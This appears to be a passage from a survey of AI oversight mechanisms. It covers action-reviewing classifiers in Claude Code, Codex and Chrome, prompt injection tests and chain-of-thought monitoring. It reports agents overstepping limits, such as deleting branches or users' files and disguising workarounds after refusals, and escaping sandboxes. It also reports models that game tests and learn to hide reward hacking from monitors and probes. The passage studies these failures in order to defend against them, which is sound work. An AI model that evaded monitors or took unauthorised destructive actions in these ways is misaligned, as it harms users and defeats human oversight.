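A mediator can also help the user correct an agent that works alone for an hour, whereas the mediators above correct a model without involving the user. *Just a Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (Chen and Chen, 2026) introduces JarvisBench, which tests mediators that follow an agent's work, answer the user's spoken questions about it, and pass the user's guidance back. The mediator is not allowed to do the task itself. When it detects trouble, such as repeated tool errors or a risky, irreversible step, it pauses the agent, describes the problem to the user, and forwards a short piece of advice.

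Chen and Chen ran four agents on 34 tasks, such as searching the web, scheduling and inspecting files, with and without a mediator based on GPT-5.4.

| Agent's model | Score alone | Score with mediator | Times guidance was passed on, over 34 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.2% | 49.1% | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 58.5% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.1% | 54.8% | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 18 |

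Every agent improved, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained nearly 12 points with about one piece of advice for every two tasks. But GPT-5.4 also simulated the user, and the baseline was an agent working alone, so the gain may come from a second capable model's advice or simply from a prompt to stop and reconsider. Real users might give better advice because they know what they want, but they might also be busy with something else and give worse advice.

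In a separate test, simulated users without expertise asked the mediator how the work was going. Another model rated 89.3% of the GPT-5.4 mediator's progress reports at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy against the record. Weaker mediators sometimes overstated the agent's progress, which is particularly unhelpful because a user who thinks the work is going well has no reason to step in.

### Should users know that a reply was altered?

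A refusal is obvious to the user, but most of the other interventions are invisible. The negotiation system's critic is told that the user will never see its messages. The system's chatbot doesn't say in its introduction that it is an AI, though it must admit this if asked. Similarly, in 2025 ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. These rules mainly help people who already suspect something, since users have to ask.

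The case for telling users when a mediator has intervened is that they make decisions based on who is answering and whether the answer is complete. Someone who chose a particular model, and perhaps pays for it, has reason to object if another one replies. A user who knows that a mediator removed part of an answer can look for it elsewhere, or report a mistake that the operator would otherwise miss. The operator's interests may also differ from the user's. For example, a bank might have its mediator delete accurate statements about customers' rights to a refund, so an edited reply can serve the operator's aims without the user knowing.

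There are practical arguments against notifying users. A notice that gives the exact reason for a change helps attackers find wording that gets through. A person in distress might take a notice as a sign that someone is watching, and stop talking. Notices would also be frequent in some systems. The negotiation critic intervened in more than a fifth of messages, and its rules cover matters as minor as bullet points. Few people would want to know that a model's first draft was too long, and if most notices are trivial, users will soon ignore the important ones.

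These objections apply more to detailed, constant notices than to disclosure itself. An operator can say that something is missing without naming the rule, which tells an attacker little more than a refusal would. It can skip notices about changes of style and keep a full record for auditors, as RAIL Guard does with its successive versions. A change of model is easy to show with a small label on the message.

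When a mediator changes the substance of a reply, the most useful disclosure is often about the facts. Waaler's chatbot, for example, tells users when its advice isn't in the manual. Likewise, the bank's customer needs to know that the bank hasn't confirmed whether her card is free. This matters more to her than knowing that a mediator deleted a sentence.

Hidden notes about a user are harder to justify, because they can influence many later replies. OpenAI's safety summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's own tests, so some probably contain errors. The announcement doesn't say whether users can read these notes. If they can't, they have no way to correct a false note, such as one that mistakes the plot of a novel for a plan to hurt someone.

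## Approving an agent's actions before they run

Coding agents run commands and edit files on a user's computer. A mediator can replace a bad sentence before the user reads it, but it can't bring back files an agent has already deleted, so these agents have usually asked for permission before any risky step. The user reads the command and clicks "approve" or "deny".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts, and that people who face many prompts stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code.

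Three deployed systems now use a second model to approve an agent's actions in place of the user: auto mode in Claude Code, Auto-review in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the User Alignment Critic in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome's critic mainly defends against prompt injection. The two coding systems also deal with overeager actions, where the agent tries to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised.

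In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and copies of it can exist both on a programmer's own machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out the ones that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Such cases are hard to catch because they involve no attacker or hostile reasoning, and each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

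### Which actions auto mode reviews

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions in the first tier run immediately, without review. They include actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and any that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

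The second tier, edits to files inside the project folder, also runs without review because the user can inspect the edits later with version control, the software that records changes to code. The third tier is everything else, including shell commands, web requests, use of outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. A mediator that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier checks these actions before they run.

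In the example, listing the branches changes nothing, so under the current rules it needs no review. The command to delete them goes to the classifier.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes all of the agent's prose and tool results. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions, but not tool calls that only look something up.

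The agent's prose could mislead the classifier, because an agent trying to finish a task may write a persuasive but false justification, such as claiming that it created the branches itself. Prompt injections usually enter through tool results, which contain web pages and files that other people wrote. The classifier often doesn't need these results to recognize a dangerous action. If the agent is about to send passwords to an unknown website, the command alone shows the danger.

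In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence over the verdict. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

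Injected text can still mislead the agent itself, so a separate scanner checks each tool result before it reaches the agent. If the result looks like an injection attempt, the scanner adds a warning to treat the text with suspicion and return to what the user asked. To succeed, an attack has to get past this scanner and then lead the agent to make a tool call that the classifier classifies as safe and in line with the user's request. The classifier never receives the injected text.

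### How the classifier decides

The classifier is a general-purpose model with a long written prompt. The fixed part of the prompt explains how to work out what a command really does. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must judge the script's contents. The rest is a policy that users can edit. It defines what belongs to their trusted environment, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the servers already linked to it.

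Anthropic's configuration guide sets out how the rules rank:

1. A "hard deny" rule blocks an action whatever the user says. The default one covers sending private data outside.
2. A "soft deny" rule blocks an action unless something below overrides it. Force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project, is in this group.
3. An "allow" rule makes an exception to a soft deny.
4. A message from the user also overrides a soft deny, but only if it specifically describes the exact action.

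Under the last rule, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but a request to "force-push this branch" does.

The agent's attempt to delete the branches fails this test. Deletion is destructive and hard to reverse, no exception covers it, and the user mentioned neither the server nor any particular branch. The classifier should therefore block the command.

### Error rates of the two stages

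The classifier uses the same model for up to two checks on each action. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model receives almost the same input again but is asked to reason carefully before deciding. The system can therefore reuse most of the computation from the first check.

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

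| | False positives, real tool calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage catches 93.4% of the overeager actions, and the two stages together catch 83%. The second stage therefore keeps about 89% of the overeager actions that reach it (83 ÷ 93.4), but only about 5% of the false alarms (0.4 ÷ 8.5).

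Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 harmless actions and 10 overeager ones. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and catch about nine overeager ones. With both stages, the system would block 40 harmless actions and catch about eight overeager ones, so about five in six blocked actions would still be harmless. Adding the second stage would avoid about 810 interruptions but miss one more overeager action. That seems a good trade unless the missed action does serious damage, such as deleting a production database.

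The 17% is based on 9 misses out of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic says the miss rate is a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reads every command.

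### Mistakes about consent

The second stage lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that reach it, but only about 4% of the synthetic attempts at data theft. This is probably because an overeager action is always related to something the user did ask for, so a model that reasons about it can find a way to justify it.

This fits what Anthropic found when it examined the misses. In most of them, the classifier had recognised the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier took this as permission to force-push. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix this, but every change did more harm than good.

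The current documentation describes strict rules for what counts as approval. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also says which branch. Each approval normally covers only one action. Prohibitions need less detail. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks every push until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides that some condition for lifting it has been met.

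If the user who wanted old branches cleaned up replies "yes, delete them", that may not be specific enough, but a message naming the two branches to delete from the server should be. Auto mode therefore still requires people's approval at times, but less often, and they must say what they are approving, which is harder to do without thinking than clicking a button.

A classifier that relies on the user's words also has a problem when someone else wrote them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. In 25 runs of that prompt, the agent handed over credentials 24 times. Because the request came from the user, a check based on the user's intent would treat it as legitimate. The later "hard deny" rule on sending data outside should help, since no request can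 override it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent can reach would have worked.

### What happens after a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent keeps working. It receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without working around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". After the classifier stops it from deleting the branches on the server, the agent might list them and ask the user which ones to remove.

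At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 reviewed actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. If every false alarm ended the session, few long tasks would finish. With deny-and-continue, the agent usually needs one extra attempt after a false alarm.

However, an agent with a dangerous plan can also try again after a block, and the classifier may miss the danger the next time, as with repeated drafts of a faulty reply. To limit this risk, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

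An agent that runs unattended has nobody to ask for approval. At launch, auto mode ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working. The classifier reviews every later action that needs review, but a persistent agent can keep trying with nobody watching. If the classifier doesn't return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

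### When one agent gives work to another

A coding agent often hands part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions. This can make an unauthorised action look authorised. If the main agent tells a subagent to delete every old branch on the server, that instruction appears in the subagent's record where the user's message would normally be. A classifier that read only this record would treat the deletion as the user's request.

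Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said. It then reviews each of the subagent's actions under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, because a prompt injection may have redirected it after it began a harmless task. If this last check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top.

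Discarding the report would be safer but would lose all of the subagent's work. The warning still helps because a main agent might otherwise trust its subagent's report more than a web page, even if the subagent copied the report from that page. Newer versions also review messages that agents send each other during a task.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as an optional research preview for Team plan customers. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team subscriptions, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, though organisations can turn it off. The default classifier, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, is now Claude Sonnet 5.

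Anthropic also changed the classifier after two weeks of tests by the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The main change gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting. In tests on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 17% for overeager actions, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, while the overeager actions came from ordinary work. Anthropic has not published a new figure for overeager actions alongside Apollo's results.

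More recently, Anthropic has tuned auto mode with a test called Siren. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) put agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. They deliberately weakened the sandboxes and placed something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

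### Codex Auto-review

In OpenAI's system, actions that go beyond the sandbox need a review. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands within these limits. It has to request permission for anything else, including network access, and in Auto-review mode the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

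- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the 7 denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone, so Auto-review cut the interruptions by a factor of 240 in this sample.

The reviewer receives more than auto mode's classifier does. According to the product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it normally gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request for approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only lookups, but rarely does. At launch the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. It weighs the likely damage against what the user asked for, and may approve a risky action that the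 user explicitly requested.

Deleting branches from a server requires network access, so the agent in the example would have to request permission. The reviewer could read the list of branches the agent had retrieved and, if it included authors and dates, might notice that several branches belonged to colleagues who were still working on them. Auto mode's classifier would have only the delete command and the user's vague request.

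When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. It must find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

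Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that human users had approved in a sample of OpenAI's traffic. It therefore rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but this is weak evidence of good judgement, because users approve nearly everything. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test set. Anthropic's auto mode caught 83%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic tested it on real actions.

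The reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. This share fell to 90.2% when the researchers included attacks that delete or tamper with data. They say that most of the extra misses were not serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision to allow them.

In their own attack tests, both human and automated, the researchers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved. They also say that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since it could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

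Auto-review also can't help users who leave it off. In July 2026, after reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, Thibault Sottiaux said this mostly happened in full access mode, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review switched on (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the cases he described, the model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

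An agent in a web browser reads text from strangers on almost every page, so Google designed the model that reviews the agent's actions to avoid that text. In the system described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), a planner model reads the page and proposes the next step, such as adding a shirt to a shopping cart. The User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, checks every proposed action before the browser carries it out.

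The critic receives only metadata describing the planner's proposed action, and none of the unfiltered page content. It decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if not. The planner then receives feedback and can try a new plan, or return control to the user after repeated failures. A variant of the critic checks whether a new website is relevant to the task before the planner can open it.

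This design is better at stopping prompt injection than overeager actions. If the user wants to buy a shirt and a product review contains hidden instructions to email the user's address book to a stranger, the critic can veto the email without having read the review, because sending it has nothing to do with buying a shirt. But if the user asks the agent to clean up old branches on a code-hosting website, the critic might well approve clicking "delete" on an old branch, because that clearly serves the goal. Auto mode checks whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action is related to the goal.

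Chrome covers some of this gap by still asking the user to approve certain steps. The agent needs permission before it opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions. The list of sites is a fixed rule, but software has to recognise which actions are consequential, and it can make mistakes. Parker gives no error rates for the critic or these other checks.

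### How much the reviewer should be shown

The biggest difference between the three designs is how much each reviewer receives.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Any action outside the safe list, the project folder and the user's narrow rules | A request to go beyond the sandbox or its permissions | Every action the planner proposes |
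| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, tool calls, standing instructions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and results | Metadata about the action |
| Main test | Did the user authorise this? | Is the risk acceptable, given what the user asked for? | Does this serve the user's goal? |
| After a denial | Agent tries another way; user takes over after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | Agent tries another way or asks; turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | Planner revises; user may take over after repeated failures |

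A reviewer that receives less information is harder to mislead because it never sees an attacker's text or the agent's justifications. But it can't trace where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, auto mode's classifier can't distinguish a job the agent found in a list from a name it made up. It also can't use a tool's output to confirm that a project is public, even if the agent has just looked this up. These gaps can cause false alarms, such as when the agent tries to delete the branch the user meant but the user described it without naming it.

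The best direct evidence for showing the classifier less is Anthropic's own comparison, in which adding prose and tool results made it perform worse. The comparison covered a small set of overeager actions and one company's models, and a stronger reviewer might make better use of the extra material.

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios on both coding products, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models without a reviewer, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of their advantage. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is well below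 the 99.3% recall in OpenAI's tests, but the attacks were different, and some of the harmful actions may never have triggered a review. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Anthropic has since found a way to give its classifier more information without exposing it to the agent's prose or to whole web pages. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether the project has any and tells the classifier. It also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. An ordinary program supplies these facts, so the agent can't put its own interpretation on them. This works only for questions that a developer has thought of in advance. For the old branches, someone would have to write a check that reports who created each branch and when anyone last used it.

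## Reading the model's reasoning, and training on what the mediator reports

Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's reasoning, because a persuasive justification might mislead it. Other mediators read the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, because it can explain an action that is hard to interpret on its own.

### What the trace adds

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails its tests. The agent could correct the program or rewrite the tests so that they always pass. Rewriting the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. A mediator that receives only the finished code has to work out what every changed line does. If the agent wrote in its reasoning trace that replacing the tests would be quicker, a mediator that reads the trace only has to find that sentence.

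In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors of coding agents detected reward hacking better when they had the trace than when they had only the actions and outputs, according to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026). *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that run text through the same layers several times. Monitors that read only the final answer did much worse than those that read only the trace. In several examples where a cue in the prompt had affected the answer, the trace openly mentioned the cue but the answer left it out, even though the researchers had asked for a brief explanation.

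All of this assumes that the trace reflects what drives the model's behaviour. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses the assumption mathematically. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and O the final answer or action. The quantity I(Z; O | X), called conditional mutual information, measures how much the trace tells a reader about the answer once the reader knows the prompt. If it is zero, the trace has no bearing on what the model did, and reading it can't help. The benefit of the trace is

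δ = α_trace − α_prompt

where α_trace is the accuracy of a monitor that reads the prompt and the trace, and α_prompt is the accuracy of one that reads only the prompt. A real monitor may gain less than an ideal one because it misunderstands some traces. An operator can usually see the model's actions too, so δ can overstate what the trace adds in practice.

A readable trace may still be useless to a monitor. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason about security vulnerabilities. Probing the models and removing some of their activations gave evidence that they represented the relevant information internally and used it. But a monitor given both the traces and the reference answer did no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

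The assumption is safer for hard tasks, where a model has to work things out in writing. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested this with school mathematics. Models with swapped traces stayed accurate on small problems, and their accuracy collapsed only on large ones, which suggests that they needed the trace only for the large problems. But even a trace that the model needs can contain a wrong derivation, and a monitor would then read the wrong explanation.

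The same paper cites a 2026 evaluation by Guan and colleagues, which found most current frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Newer models may be less monitorable. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less monitorable than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models can also control what they write in their traces. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

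### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI relies on traces to supervise the coding agents its staff use. A monitor running on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. The monitor receives the whole session, including the agent's reasoning and every tool call and result, and gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level.

Tarre reports that by March 2026 the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which is meant for serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims of its own.

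The monitor mostly found agents that too readily worked around restrictions to finish a task, especially when the wording of the request encouraged it. After being refused access, one agent tried several workarounds, disguising some of them, before it switched to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to its own instructions to the agent and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

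OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is a weak test of recall, because employees report only what they notice, and misbehaviour that a busy programmer notices is probably easy for a monitor to catch. Suppose 100 sessions contain misbehaviour, blatant in 20 and subtle in 80, and employees report 10 of the blatant cases. A monitor that catches all 20 blatant cases and 20 of the subtle ones flags everything the employees reported, but its recall is only 40%.

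OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on ordinary traffic. The latest version of the monitor made no mistakes in a separate test where an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several ways. The lack of alerts at the highest level is also hard to interpret, because a model with hidden aims would have a strong reason to keep them out of its trace. The monitor's recall could therefore be lowest for the behaviour that this level is meant to catch.

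### How a penalty teaches a model to hide

OpenAI's staff read the monitor's reports and changed the agent's instructions. A developer could go further and use the verdicts in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The developer would subtract points from the reward whenever the mediator flags an attempt. If the mediator reads the trace, this can go wrong as follows:

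1. The model makes many attempts at a task. Some are honest, and some cheat. Most of the cheating attempts mention the cheat in the trace, but a few happen not to.
2. The mediator flags the cheats that the model mentioned, and they lose points. The silent cheats keep their full reward.
3. Training makes the silent cheats more likely and the openly discussed ones less likely. On a hard task, honest attempts often fail, so they may earn less than silent cheats.
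4. After many rounds, the model cheats as often as before, or more often, but seldom writes about it. The mediator flags fewer attempts, and the developer may conclude that the penalty worked.

This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive, as long as its outputs vary and the reward favours the attempts the mediator misses.

The same thing can happen to a mediator that reads only the model's replies. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems without a reasoning trace. The model earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests, which it could also do by overwriting them. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the researchers put the expected reward at 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt,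 given that honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. A penalty of 3 points gives both figures:

- Cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- Honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty scores higher here, but only while the monitor catches more than 75% of cheats. If the model finds a way of cheating that the monitor catches half the time, cheating earns 2 points on average, more than honesty does.

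When Wong and colleagues used real monitors, most of the training runs ended in reward hacking. Cheating answers increasingly came with reassuring explanations, which made a language model judge more likely to pass them. The share of cheating answers with a block of explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% with one.

A low monitor score at the end of training is therefore poor evidence that the model behaves well. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. They counted an answer as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. They used three monitors, one of which was a probe. The other two cut the model's reasoning short, made it answer at once, and checked whether it had already settled on its final answer.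 An early decision suggests cheating because the model can copy the visible test's expected result without solving the problem.

| Monitor used in training | Monitor's typical score at the end | Answers that cheated, by run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 98.4% |
| Early-decision check at five points | 0 | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% |
| Early-decision check at one point | 0 | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% |
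| Probe | Almost 0 | 95.3%, 96.1%, 96.9% |

Runs with the same monitor that differed only in their random starting point ended with the same typical score but very different amounts of cheating. In the worst runs, the model had learned to put generic planning at the start of its reasoning and decide on the cheat later. The probe had a simpler fault. Zhou and Tao had validated it on activations at the end of the code, but during training it read them at a later point, where its score was close to zero from the start. Three runs per monitor are too few to rank the monitors, but they show that a developer has to check behaviour separately, for example with hidden tests.

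### Google's accidental case

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng quotes. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

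A mediator that caught every shortcut mentioned in the trace, and no others, would have had a recall of 88.8% at the start of this run and 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. Since the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, the 61% drop probably came mostly from it discussing them in fewer or different words. A developer who tracked only those words would have seen what looked like a big improvement while the model took more shortcuts.

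In a comparable Google run, the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, and the frequency of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Leaving the trace out of the reward may not fully protect it. Zhou and Tao cite work showing that training on outputs alone can also lead a model to obscure its reasoning, and that this behaviour can spread to other tasks. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a study in which models learned to omit misbehaviour from their traces after training only on documents that described a monitor.

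### The case for training on verdicts

A developer who finds reward hacking but doesn't penalise it is still training the model to do it, because the hacks keep earning full reward. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that models that learn simple hacks can progress to complex ones and become misaligned in ways unrelated to the original task. A partly effective penalty might therefore be better than none. Wong and colleagues also tested improved monitors in two other settings, where a model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis or by adding invented facts to a biography. Some of these monitors kept reward hacking at its level before training.

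Their experiments suggest several conditions for using verdicts this way. One is that the monitor's mistakes should have no pattern the model can learn. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to which monitor will work. Real monitors always have some pattern to their mistakes, so a developer can only approximate this condition.

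It also helps if the monitor stays accurate as the model changes. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before giving a verdict helped one judge and hurt another. A probe trained on cheats from earlier runs prevented reward hacking when the researchers repeated those runs, and suppressed it in new runs. In the new runs, however, the model's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score, so the model had begun to evade the probe even though it wasn't cheating much.

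Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but led to evasion more often, so penalties should be heavy and frequent enough to discourage cheating without dominating the reward. Easier problems also helped, probably because honest attempts at them succeed more often. In the example above, raising the success rate of honest attempts from 35% to 70% would increase their expected reward from 1.25 to 2.3.

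Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, doubts that better monitors can solve the problem. As long as breaking a rule yields more reward on average than following it, even after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle. More training can then make the model better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because a model that can distinguish the two kinds of training may learn to follow the rules in only one. Baum calls this a cat-and-mouse game that developers might have to win every time.

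The disagreement is about whether a monitor can keep catching cheating by a model it helps to train. The experiments can't settle this for the strongest systems, since Wong and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters for at most 400 steps, and Zhou and Tao trained one with 8 billion for 120 steps. For now, it seems sensible to keep the reasoning trace and at least one reliable check of behaviour out of the reward. Developers can still act on a monitor's findings by fixing the tests or instructions that allowed or encouraged the cheating, as OpenAI did. This puts much less pressure on the model to hide its cheating, but a developer who keeps making changes until the alerts stop could still select for a model whose cheating the monitor misses.

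Another option is to train the model to write more informative traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. Further training with a method based on mutual information made the monitor more useful again. Longer traces explain little of the gain. A comparison model rewarded for length wrote traces of almost the same average length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheats. The improvement might not last if the developer went back to penalising what the monitor finds.

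### Turning internal activity into text

If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a mediator has to look at their activations. A probe can detect only what its developers trained it to detect in them. Newer tools describe the activations in words, which may reveal a problem nobody thought to look for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes an activation in text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to contain information about the activation. Training does not directly reward the text for being true or easy to understand, but tests showed that the descriptions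 became more informative as training went on.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. A monitor reading the model's reasoning trace would have missed this belief, which matters because a model that thinks it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

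A second tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that leaves out groups of activations that give poor results. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

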